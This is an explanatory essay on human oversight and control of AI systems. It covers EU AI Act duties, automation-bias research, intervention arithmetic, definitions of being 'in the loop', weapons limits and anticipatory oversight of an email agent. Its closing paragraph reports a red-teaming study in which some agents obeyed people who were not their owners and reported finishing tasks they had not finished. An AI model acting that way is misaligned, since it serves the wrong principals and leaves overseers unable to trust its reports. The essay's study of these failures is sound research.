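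The duties in Article 14 fall mainly on the company that provides the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause people to over-rely on AI. For example, a provider can't stop a care home from giving one nurse three robots to watch, even if the manual warns about over-reliance.

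When a system identifies people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each would wrongly confirm one false match in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would both confirm only one in 25. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, so the real benefit is probably smaller. The rule has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is considered disproportionate under the law.

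None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them after technical standards and national authorities fell behind schedule. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover military systems such as air-defence batteries.

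### How reliability can weaken oversight

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they think people do it badly, and then ask people to make sure the machine does it well. When the machine is nearly always right, this supervision makes people complacent, over-reliant or too timid to object, which John Zerilli and colleagues call the *control problem*.

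Human supervision of an AI system can fail in four ways. People may be unable to follow what the machine does, as when trading software buys and sells faster than anyone can read. They can't keep their attention on a screen where almost nothing happens, and Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour even for highly motivated people. They come to assume the machine is infallible, and they lose the skills they would need to take over.

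A study of colonoscopies suggests that doctors' skills might fade quickly once they start using AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. Doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall.

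Zerilli and colleagues make the important point that complacency is a problem only with machines that are reliable but imperfect. A nurse will watch a robot closely if it gets one delivery in ten wrong, and if a robot never makes a mistake, it does the residents no harm that she has stopped looking. Some invented figures show what can happen in between:

| Robot's error rate | Share of errors the nurse misses | Errors that reach residents in 10,000 deliveries |
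|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 50 |
| 1% | 70% | 70 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 9.5 |

Here a tenfold improvement in the robot leaves residents slightly worse off, because the nurse stops paying attention. A further tenfold improvement makes them much safer, even though she now misses nearly everything. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that in high-stakes work people should generally avoid the middle range and use such systems only if they are considerably better than a human expert.

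That is sound advice about safety, but it doesn't restore anyone's control. The nurse with the best robot no longer worries about the tablets, but has also given up real authority over them.

### The arithmetic of intervention

Overseers face a further difficulty that has nothing to do with boredom. Suppose an overseer catches 80% of a system's errors and wrongly flags 2% of its correct outputs. The share of her interventions that are right depends on how often the system errs:

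share right = 0.8e ÷ (0.8e + 0.02(1 − e)),

where e is the system's error rate. In 10,000 cases, the figures are:

| | System errs in 5% of cases | System errs in 0.1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 500 | 10 |
| Errors she catches | 400 | 8 |
| Correct outputs she wrongly flags | 190 | 200 |
| Share of her interventions that are right | 68% | 4% |

Her skill is the same in both columns, but in the right-hand one her colleagues see her raise 208 alarms, 200 of them false. To be right in 68% of her interventions again, she would have to cut her false alarms from one in 50 correct outputs to about one in 2,600.

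Most people in her position would change how they work. If she checks 50 cases a day, she will see a real error about once a month, and she may have to justify every objection. Sterz and colleagues note that requiring overseers to explain themselves can encourage them to pay attention, but the prospect of filing a report can also discourage them from overriding a system. She may well decide to object only when she is certain. If her false alarms fall to one in 1,000 and she catches only half the errors, a third of her interventions are right, which looks far better on her record, but she now misses five errors in every ten instead of two.

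Laboratory studies suggest that people drift in this direction. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images, like those on an airport scanner, for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The 80% catch rate in the right-hand column is therefore probably too high.

The calculation is less discouraging if an intervention only sends a case for review. An airline would willingly investigate 26 warnings to find one real fault. False alarms do much more harm when the overseer's decision is final, because each one then adds an error.

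### What experiments have found

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of it in 2012. When they pooled results from medical software, they found that doctors were about 26% more likely to make a wrong decision when they received wrong advice than when they received none.

Expertise reduces people's tendency to follow an AI's wrong suggestions but doesn't remove it. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced gave the right assessment 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

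People don't always defer to software, and the evidence from one system is mixed. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to score the risk to children when someone calls its child-welfare hotline. Virginia Eubanks reported in *Automating Inequality* that staff were tempted to adjust their own estimates to match the software's. But when a fault caused the software to display wrong scores for a time, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one. The staff had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could compare the score with other information. The radiologists had only the image, and the suggestion influenced how they read it.

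The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

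Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. When sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they managed only 69%. This may be because people who are good at a task can also tell when to take advice about it. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

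These results give little support for using overseers to improve accuracy, particularly as AI now outperforms people at many more tasks than it did in 2023. But in most of the experiments, people received advice about individual cases rather than supervising a running system. Expecting a person and an AI together to outperform the better of the two alone is also a demanding standard, because an organisation can't leave decisions to the better one unless it knows which one that is.

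Later research has tested ways to help people rely on AI only when it is right, such as explaining the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 of these studies. The measures helped in seven studies, did harm in five, and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the review can't establish how well overseers with training would do.

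Raees and Papangelis also warn against two common measures of success, people's stated trust in a system and their accuracy, because neither shows whether people rely on the system appropriately. Someone who always agrees with a 95% accurate system will be right 95% of the time without noticing any of its errors.

### When an overseer has only one option

Designers sometimes try to help overseers by removing dangerous options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with 274 people who monitored a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short videos of flights. When something went wrong, such as a change in the weather, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI either left all six actions available or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The AI always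 left the correct action available in the first nine flights, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

People with a single option made better and faster decisions than the other groups. They also felt less responsible, and felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. Accuracy and feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six options. The experiment was large enough to detect medium-sized differences but could have missed small ones.

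The only support that measurably improved results left people nothing to decide. That is awkward for anyone who hopes to combine an AI's accuracy with a person's responsibility. But designers may be able to remove several bad options without making overseers feel uninvolved.

But people can feel responsible without being responsible. The participants answered these questions straight after the tenth flight, in which no available action could have saved the drone. By the conditions of Sterz, who also worked on the drone study, none of them was responsible for that crash, because none of them could have prevented it. Those who had been given a choice still felt more responsible than those who had not. Faas and colleagues recognise the danger that designers might offer people a choice that makes no difference. They also acknowledge that their participants were not expert overseers and that nothing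 real was at stake.

### From trivial monitoring to full interaction

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) defines different ways of being "in the loop" using the *oracle machine*, an idea from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is an imaginary computer that can pause to ask an outside source, the oracle, a question and then use the answer. In the paper's version, the oracle is a person.

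They call a question *real* if different answers could lead the machine to different outputs. Telling the machine to stop doesn't count as an answer. They then define three kinds of involvement:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the machine asks no real questions, and the person can only let it finish or stop it.
- In *endpoint action*, it asks exactly one real question, at the end, and the answer is the output.
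- In *involved interaction*, it asks more than one, with no limit fixed in advance.

For example, if software that plans car journeys offers a single route, the driver can only accept or reject it, which is trivial monitoring. If it offers the fastest route, the cheapest and one with plenty of petrol stations, her choice is an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, she might say that she wants to visit her sister. The software would ask when, and who else was coming, and might suggest a train on a different day.

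In mathematical terms, endpoint action is a many-one reduction and involved interaction is a Turing reduction. With the same person as oracle, a machine can solve more problems if it is allowed to keep asking questions. Treating people as oracles has limits, however. A machine that asks 20 yes-or-no questions could in theory present all the combinations of answers as one choice at the end, but its user would have to choose from more than a million options.

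The definitions help to identify arrangements in which the human's role looks more meaningful than it is. In 2023 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies lenders with credit scores. The court treated the decision as automated where a lender relied heavily on the score, even though someone at the bank formally made it. Chiodo and colleagues describe this as trivial monitoring disguised as endpoint action. They think the law should require at least endpoint action in high-stakes settings, and ideally involved interaction.

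Calling the power to stop a machine "trivial" is slightly unfair, because that power may be all the overseer of a lift needs. The classification also covers only the effect of a person's answers and leaves out whether the person knows what to answer. When Notre-Dame caught fire in 2019, the response depended on a single human check. This was endpoint action, and the people involved had plenty of influence over the outcome. But the alarm displayed little more than the word "fire", and the employee who saw it was on his third day in the job. The guard he sent went up to the wrong attic, and more than half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

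Chiodo and colleagues also find a tension between explanation and responsibility. The more a person and a machine exchange questions and answers, the more the result can reflect the person's judgement, but the harder it becomes to explain afterwards what each contributed. If a loan officer only approves a score, investigators know what she did, though she may have understood very little. If she exchanged 40 questions and answers with the system, their contributions are harder to separate, because her answers affected what it asked next and its questions affected how she saw the applicant.

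They call this trade-off unavoidable, which seems too strong, because they treat predicting what will happen as the same problem as explaining what did happen. Forty yes-or-no answers allow about a trillion different conversations, but a log has to record only the one that took place. Investigators could rerun the software with a different answer to the twelfth question, but they couldn't find out whether the officer would then have answered the remaining 28 differently, so they may never learn which answer was decisive.

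People may be responsible for an outcome even if no one can tell which contribution decided it. Two people who write a book together can both answer for it even if neither remembers who wrote which sentence. Chiodo and colleagues mention a British precedent. Workers who had breathed asbestos under several employers couldn't prove whose fibres had made them ill, and in 2006 the House of Lords held each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Similarly, a loan officer who knew what she was doing and could have changed the outcome is responsible for it, regardless of which of her answers decided it.

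### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for the opposite case, in which it is easy to find someone to blame but unfair to blame them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

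Chiodo and colleagues discuss a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's experimental cars killed a woman crossing an American road outside a marked crossing. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Nobody had programmed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings, so it spent most of that time classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the operator at the wheel 0.2 seconds before the impact, about as long as a person takes to react. Uber expected its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and this one had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. Prosecutors charged the operator but did not charge Uber.

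She was partly to blame. She had been looking down for the last six seconds, allegedly at her phone, and an attentive driver might have seen the woman and braked without a warning. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had causal power, and would have had epistemic access if she had looked up. She wasn't paying attention, partly by choice and partly because her employer had given her a job that people are known to do badly. Blaming only her ignores everyone who decided that a bored person with a fifth of a second's warning was an adequate safeguard.

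A nurse who signs a form after every round could easily be blamed for a robot's mistake. If a resident dies because the robot followed an old prescription, investigators will find her signature first. The form doesn't help her spot the error, but it lets the manager and the supplier hold her responsible.

### Dropping the overseer or redesigning the role

One response to this evidence is to stop requiring people to oversee individual decisions. Overseers can make a good system's results worse if they correct it often, and they add only formal approval if they never correct it. Removing them would also be more honest, because an organisation with no overseer to blame has to answer for the system. Ben Green, a critic of human oversight whose work Sterz and colleagues discuss, wants organisations to show that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so.

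The other response is that most of the overseers in these studies had badly designed jobs. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted a clear account of their responsibilities, and colleagues to talk to. The workshops didn't measure whether working this way catches more errors.

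Other research gives some grounds for optimism. Sterz and colleagues report that people become better at spotting a system's errors if they see some during training. The system's answer also influences people less if they form their own view before seeing it, although they tend to dislike working this way. In another method, the system narrows the possible answers to a set that very probably contains the right one. If only one answer is left, the system goes ahead, and if there are several, a person chooses. For certain tasks, people are more accurate when they choose from such a set. Unlike the drone experiment, where people had to respond to every emergency, this method saves their attention for cases in which the system is uncertain.

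Organisations can also plant errors for overseers to find, as airports do when they insert pictures of fake weapons into scans of real luggage. Suppose a system errs in 10 of 10,000 cases and its owner adds 100 planted errors. An overseer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct outputs is now right in about 31% of her interventions instead of 4%. She sees an error about twice a week instead of once a month, and her employer learns what share of the planted errors she catches. If she catches only 10%, the employer knows that the oversight isn't working and can't fairly blame her for the next failure. However, the planted errors include only kinds that somebody has thought of.

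Which response is right depends mainly on whether the overseer has something that the system lacks. The hotline staff in Pennsylvania, for example, had heard the caller's voice, and a doctor may know that her patient's daughter is going on holiday. But if the overseer sees only what the system has seen, and experiments show that the system reads it better, then keeping the overseer for the sake of accuracy is a mistake. There may be other reasons to keep a person there, such as a defendant's claim to a hearing, but a court should then choose and train people for that purpose.

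The care home should probably redesign the nurse's job. Watching 200 correct deliveries a night wastes her time and makes her inattentive. She could instead check the few prescriptions that doctors have changed since the day before, and look in on any residents who seem unwell. That way, she would have found out about the heart drug, which she could not have done by watching the robot.

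## Control through limits set in advance and goals that can be changed

A nurse who checks the changed prescriptions before a robot starts its round does most of her useful work before the robot moves. Similarly, a soldier who fires a long-range missile can do nothing more once it is on its way. Wood argues that people can control a system without taking any part while it acts, and defends this even for weapons that are off the loop.

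Wood's opponents include Human Rights Watch, which argued in 2016 that people should control individual attacks and not just overall operations. Wood calls demands like this a "ban in disguise" because they rule out every off-the-loop weapon by definition, including missile defences that armed forces have used for decades and that must react without waiting for a person. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", where people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them. In Wood's view, control requires people in the policy loop but not in the firing loop.

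### Limiting an anti-tank weapon

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can't distinguish a tank from a bulldozer. It finds its targets by radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground, so it won't attack cars but may attack a large tractor. An officer who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night, when enemy tanks are still deployed but farmers aren't working.

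Suppose the weapon mistakes every tractor it meets for a tank and attacks it, and would meet a tractor on 20% of daytime missions but only 0.5% of night missions. By launching it at night, the officer makes such an attack 40 times less likely, even though the weapon is no better at telling tractors from tanks.

Officers can limit a weapon through its hardware too. A weapon that carries one grenade can't bring down a block of flats, and one with a range of five miles can't reach a city 50 miles away. A timer can switch the weapon off after an hour. Officers can also set the targeting rules, such as a list of markings that rule out an attack or the number of sensors that must identify a target before the weapon fires.

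Requiring sensors to agree makes a weapon miss more real targets. Suppose a better weapon has a radar and a camera, each of which mistakes one tractor in ten for a tank and recognises 90% of real tanks. If their errors are unrelated, requiring both to agree cuts the mistakes to one tractor in 100, but the weapon then recognises only 81% of tanks. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, an officer might have to stop relying on the vibration sensor. Wood therefore insists that users be competent, which means they must know a system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do and know how to limit what it might do.

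Control through limits set in advance requires more than predictability. Test results may show that a weapon confuses tractors with tanks, but someone still has to judge whether a particular valley will be free of tractors on a particular night, and accept the remaining risk. If an army launched the weapon automatically wherever anyone reported a tank, the weapon would be just as predictable, but nobody would be using the test results to control it.

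### Extending the will or offloading it

Wood calls a system "will-extending" if it carries out what its user has decided. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do this, each vehicle it hits results from that decision. With a "will-offloading" system, the user lets the machine decide. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets for a person to approve. Because the recommendation comes first, it influences everything the person thinks afterwards, and people who trust the software more than themselves end up approving its recommendations without thinking them through.

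An officer who approves a hundred targets from a list may therefore have less control than one who launches a weapon that nobody can call back. This reverses the usual ranking, in which a human in the loop has the most control and a human off the loop has the least. It also fits the evidence that people tend to accept a machine's suggestions.

Whether people keep control depends more on how they decide than on which machine they use. Wood accepts that good design and training can make decision-support software an aid to judgement. With off-the-loop weapons, however, software can replace judgement. If planning software suggests the grid square, the hour and the sensor settings, and the officer simply clicks "accept", she has offloaded her will before the launch.

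Wood is also too willing to say that people control unpredictable systems. If the anti-tank weapon destroys a bulldozer by mistake, Wood says the weapon was still under meaningful human control, because the officer knew the risk and took it. That seems right when the risk is known and small. But Wood also writes that people control even potentially unpredictable systems, and that the unpredictability counts against the lawfulness of using them, not against control. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that users can reasonably foresee the outcome.

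### When limits set in advance fail

Limits on where a system may operate depend on what people know about the place. In Minab, restricting the strike to a site listed in the records as military would not have protected the school.

The situation can also change after launch. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire ten minutes into a mission, a weapon with a one-hour timer may go on attacking for another 50 minutes. The timer limits how long the weapon can keep attacking after its commander wants it to stop. A landmine without a timer can kill people decades after a peace treaty.

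Wood has good reason to exclude systems that learn while in use. If the anti-tank weapon learned during a mission to attack quieter vehicles as well, cars would be at risk. The officer's decision to avoid farms and building sites would not protect them, because she based it on how the weapon behaved before the mission. Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith, and does not claim that control alone makes a weapon acceptable.

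The method is hardest to apply in open settings. An officer can confine a weapon to a grid square, but a professor can't set a comparable limit on an AI agent that answers her email, because anyone may write to it about anything.

### An agenda for an AI agent

Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a professor's correspondence, which amounts to dozens of messages an hour. If it handled 40 an hour for eight hours and she spent 30 seconds checking each one, she would spend two hours and 40 minutes a day on checking, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent. If she looked only at a summary every few months, she would discover problems too late. Baum and colleagues therefore propose *anticipatory oversight*, in which she does most of her work before and after the agent acts.

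She begins by writing a *normative agenda*, which sets the conditions for delegating the work. It covers the job's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, what the agent should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand the decision back to her. She might write that the agent should keep her mornings free, must never send unpublished work outside her group, and should treat supervising students as more important than giving interviews. The agent should ask her when it is unsure, when a case is unlike earlier ones, or when a lot is at stake.

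The work then cycles through three phases. In the specification phase, she writes the agenda, perhaps testing it on simulated messages. In the action phase, the agent works alone and involves her only if one of the agenda's escalation conditions is met. In the inspection phase, she checks what the agent did and revises the agenda.

Suppose that in one week the agent receives 40 meeting requests, ten of them from students. It refuses eight of the students and four of the other 30 people. Every refusal has a decent reason, but the professor is dismayed that it turned away 80% of the students and only 13% of everyone else. She may realise only now that she never wrote down that students come first. She adds this priority to the agenda, with a rule that the agent must ask her before refusing a third student in any week.

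Baum and colleagues compare this with ordinary management. Peter Drucker advised managers to set goals and constraints beforehand and assess the results afterwards, instead of interfering while their staff work. But a human assistant learns a great deal from colleagues, and the professor can ask him whether he understands why something matters. She can't rely on either with an AI agent, so she has to write down much that she would leave unsaid with a person.

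The agenda is useful only if the technology supports it. The professor must be able to express reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules. She also needs records she can read, because a million machine-readable justifications would not help her. Her changes must take effect quickly. If she inspects the agent's work every week but each change takes three weeks to reach it, she will keep reading about mistakes she has already tried to correct.

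Escalation conditions are the weakest part of the scheme, because many of them depend on what the agent notices. A separate program can count refusals and block the third. But suppose a student writes a long message about room bookings and mentions in the last line that she is thinking of dropping out. The agent will ask the professor about this only if it recognises that the line matters. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Kilov and colleagues found that language models did well on neatly packaged moral problems but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts from irrelevant detail.

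### Who has to answer when something goes wrong

Baum and colleagues describe four ways in which the cycle can fail, and say who would have to answer for each.

| Failure | How it might happen to the professor | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never writes down that students come first | The professor |
| Translation | She writes it down, but the software turns it into a fixed list of names that leaves out new students | The provider |
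| Compliance | The agent forwards an unpublished manuscript although the agenda forbids it | The provider |
| Inspection | She skips her weekly review, or the records are unreadable | The professor if she skipped it, the provider if the records are unreadable |

The agent can still do harm when none of these failures occurs. The professor may have written a good agenda and read the records carefully, but a colleague's confidential draft leaks in a way nobody could have foreseen. Many philosophers would see a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues, including the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, argue that she has *strict moral answerability*, which means she owes her colleague an explanation even though she may deserve no blame, much as strict liability in law doesn't depend on intention or negligence. She might show that she did nothing wrong, or admit that the agenda was flawed but explain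 why she couldn't reasonably have known. If neither is true, she may deserve blame.

David Shoemaker's work suggests an objection. He argues that people are answerable for something only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and they have no such opportunity when a leak is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that people can also respond to those reasons earlier, by taking precautions against that type of harm. The professor had an opportunity to take such precautions every time she revised the agenda.

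The reply works for people who could take precautions. If the provider replaced the model overnight without telling her, she had little chance to guard against its new behavior, and the provider seems to be the one who should answer for it. In other cases, both may have to answer. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that more responsibility for one party means less for the other, so each can owe the colleague a full explanation.

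Strict answerability partly addresses Sparrow's worry that nobody would answer for what a machine did. But it doesn't settle who should pay compensation or whether anyone had control. For example, a dog's owner owes an explanation to the person it bit, even if the lead snapped and the owner couldn't stop the dog.

### The illusion of control

An obvious objection to this scheme is that it produces a lot of paperwork, such as agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions, which looks like control whether or not anyone exercises it. The professor could download a standard agenda and tick a box every Friday, and that might satisfy an auditor.

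Baum and colleagues accept that their framework can't prevent this, but they think it makes the illusion easier to spot. A real agenda contains reasons as well as rules, and a real inspection looks at patterns over many decisions. Their view seems a little optimistic now that a language model can write an agenda that sounds thoughtful in seconds.

Their definition of tracking suggests a better test, which is to change the agenda and see whether the agent's behaviour changes with it. If the professor moves students from the bottom of her priorities to the top and the agent still refuses 80% of them, her agenda isn't controlling its behaviour. The test should also cover the professor, whose agent would handle about 80,000 messages in a working year at 320 a day. If she never revised the agenda in that time, she probably wasn't reading the records.

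The scheme also requires regular attention from a busy professor, and Baum and colleagues warn that it will fail if her employer doesn't give her time for it. They limit their account of responsibility to one person and the agents she supervises, so it doesn't yet cover groups of agents that negotiate with one another or organisations in which several people share oversight. An employer or funder may also dictate part of the agenda, so the professor can be answerable for rules she would not have chosen.

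### Setting goals as well as achieving them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control by what people want to achieve rather than by the machine. People have control when they can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, and an honest lottery player doesn't control whether they win, because they can't do so reliably. Controlling things isn't enough to achieve a goal, since a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will stay hungry.

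On their account, control has four requirements, which a delivery company can illustrate:

- *Setting and resetting goals.* The company decides to promise next-day delivery, and can withdraw the promise in a snowstorm.
- *A working control loop.* It finds out that a road is closed, chooses another route and sends the van that way, then checks again.
- *Requisite variety.* It has enough spare vans, drivers and routes to cope with the problems that arise.
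- *Aligned subgoals.* Its drivers' bonuses reward them for delivering parcels on time and undamaged, not just for driving fast.

Reliability belongs mainly to the last three. Chin and colleagues stress that these describe how to achieve goals that somebody has already set, and that people who can't set or reset goals aren't fully in control. If nobody at the company can withdraw the next-day promise, it has lost some control even if every van runs perfectly. A court has also lost some control if it can't stop its software from applying an abolished offence, and the problem is worse when the software rarely fails.

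Control in this sense always belongs to someone in particular and covers a particular level of decision. The delivery company controls when parcels arrive but not how each driver steers. The infusion pump's manufacturer, not the ward's doctors, controls its maximum dose. Saying that the pump is "under human control" therefore leaves out what the patient most needs to know, which is who controls which decisions.

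The definition has no moral content, so a general who sets out to massacre a town and reliably does so counts as fully in control. Unlike Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Chin and colleagues don't require anyone to understand their own responsibility for what happens. Their account explains how people lose control better than it shows who should answer for the results.

### Ashby's law

The idea of requisite variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His 1956 law limits how much anyone can achieve with only a few responses.

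Suppose the wind can push a landing drone between one and 12 metres east of its target, in whole metres. The pilot sees how far it has drifted and can leave it alone, move it four metres west, or move it eight metres west. If it has drifted seven metres, she moves it back four and it lands three metres east of the target. She can always land it one, two, three or four metres from the target, but she can't reduce these four outcomes to three. Each outcome can result from at most three of the 12 possible drifts, one for each of her three responses, so there must be at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes. To land the drone on the same spot every time, she would need 12 responses.

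The calculation assumes that the disturbance and the response together determine the outcome, and that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to different outcomes. It also counts outcomes regardless of how good they are. If the landing pad extends five metres in every direction, all four outcomes are fine and the pilot needs no more responses.

A stop button can be very useful because it often makes the second assumption false. Stopping a faulty lift leaves it standing still whether the problem was a door or a motor, so one response deals with many faults. An aircraft in mid-air has no equivalent. The power to stop a system therefore gives an overseer much more control where stopping is safe than where it isn't.

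Limits set in advance work by reducing the number of disturbances. If the pilot flies only when the drift will be one, two or three metres, three corrections, one for each distance, are enough to land the drone on target every time. Wood's officer does much the same when she avoids farmland. The professor has less control over what people write to her agent, so she relies more on giving it better responses, including asking her.

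Chin and colleagues distinguish the responses a system could make from those it will make. The infusion pump can physically deliver the higher dose that one patient needs, but its limit prevents this. They describe a general trade-off in which rules that keep the parts of an organisation in line also tend to limit how those parts can respond to unexpected events. To guard against typing errors without blocking every unusual prescription, the hospital could ask for a pump that exceeds the limit only after a second doctor confirms the dose.

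### Design frameworks and what has been tested

Engineers need more specific guidance than a definition of control. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that a system should have. The paper starts with the operating conditions that carmakers already define for automated driving, such as types of road and weather, and adds moral limits. For example, people can use a hammer as a weapon, but they ought to use it for nails. Together, these conditions and limits form the system's *moral operational design domain*, which is the source of the moral boundaries that Kozlovski discusses.

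People and machines also need compatible models of the task and of each other. An accident can easily happen if a driver thinks the car is steering while its software leaves the steering to the driver. The people involved need enough ability and authority for the responsibility they bear. Finally, investigators must be able to link what the system does to particular human decisions, and the people who make those decisions must know at the time that they are responsible.

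Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of software that scores job applicants' video interviews. The employer sets the pass mark but gets no explanation of the scores. A manager who signs off on the results has the authority to reject them but little ability to judge them, so signing shouldn't make her solely responsible if an applicant is unfairly rejected. The researchers consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, and they do not specify how much of each is enough.

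Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, focuses more on who can change a system once it is in use. The user and perhaps a remote supervisor are closest to the machine, its designers and the people who train its users are further away, and regulators, governments and the wider public are further still. Applying the four properties to the hospital ward would show that doctors are responsible for doses they lack the authority to give. Calvert's framework would help identify who could fix this, such as the manufacturer through a software update or a regulator through a new rule.

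Calvert and Wood disagree about learning. Calvert counts a machine's learning from experience as one way to improve human control, along with users' growing skill and designers' updates. This assumes that the machine learns what people want it to. A discharge system that learns from readmissions would get better at sending sick patients home to places where they would use a different hospital. Designers' updates can also be mistaken, but somebody has decided to make them and can be asked why.

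Neither framework was published with a trial. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate theirs with imagined cases, and Calvert collected no data. Some of the engineering they draw on has been in use for longer. Aircraft software can block commands that would take a plane outside its safe limits, and geofencing keeps drones out of certain areas. These examples show that engineers can enforce some limits, but they don't show whether the right people chose those limits.

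Calvert finds that progress on putting meaningful human control into practice has stalled in defence, while researchers on automated driving have developed a way to score how much control each person involved can exert. The question is less pressing for surgical robots because they mostly copy a surgeon's movements under direct supervision.

Baum and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which Shapira and colleagues deliberately tried to make working AI agents fail and recorded eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and others reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. Baum and colleagues conclude that current agents don't seem to meet the requirements of their scheme, and that people should put off high-risk uses until they do. Even for her email, the professor can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did that week, so she should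 sometimes compare it with her diary and sent messages.
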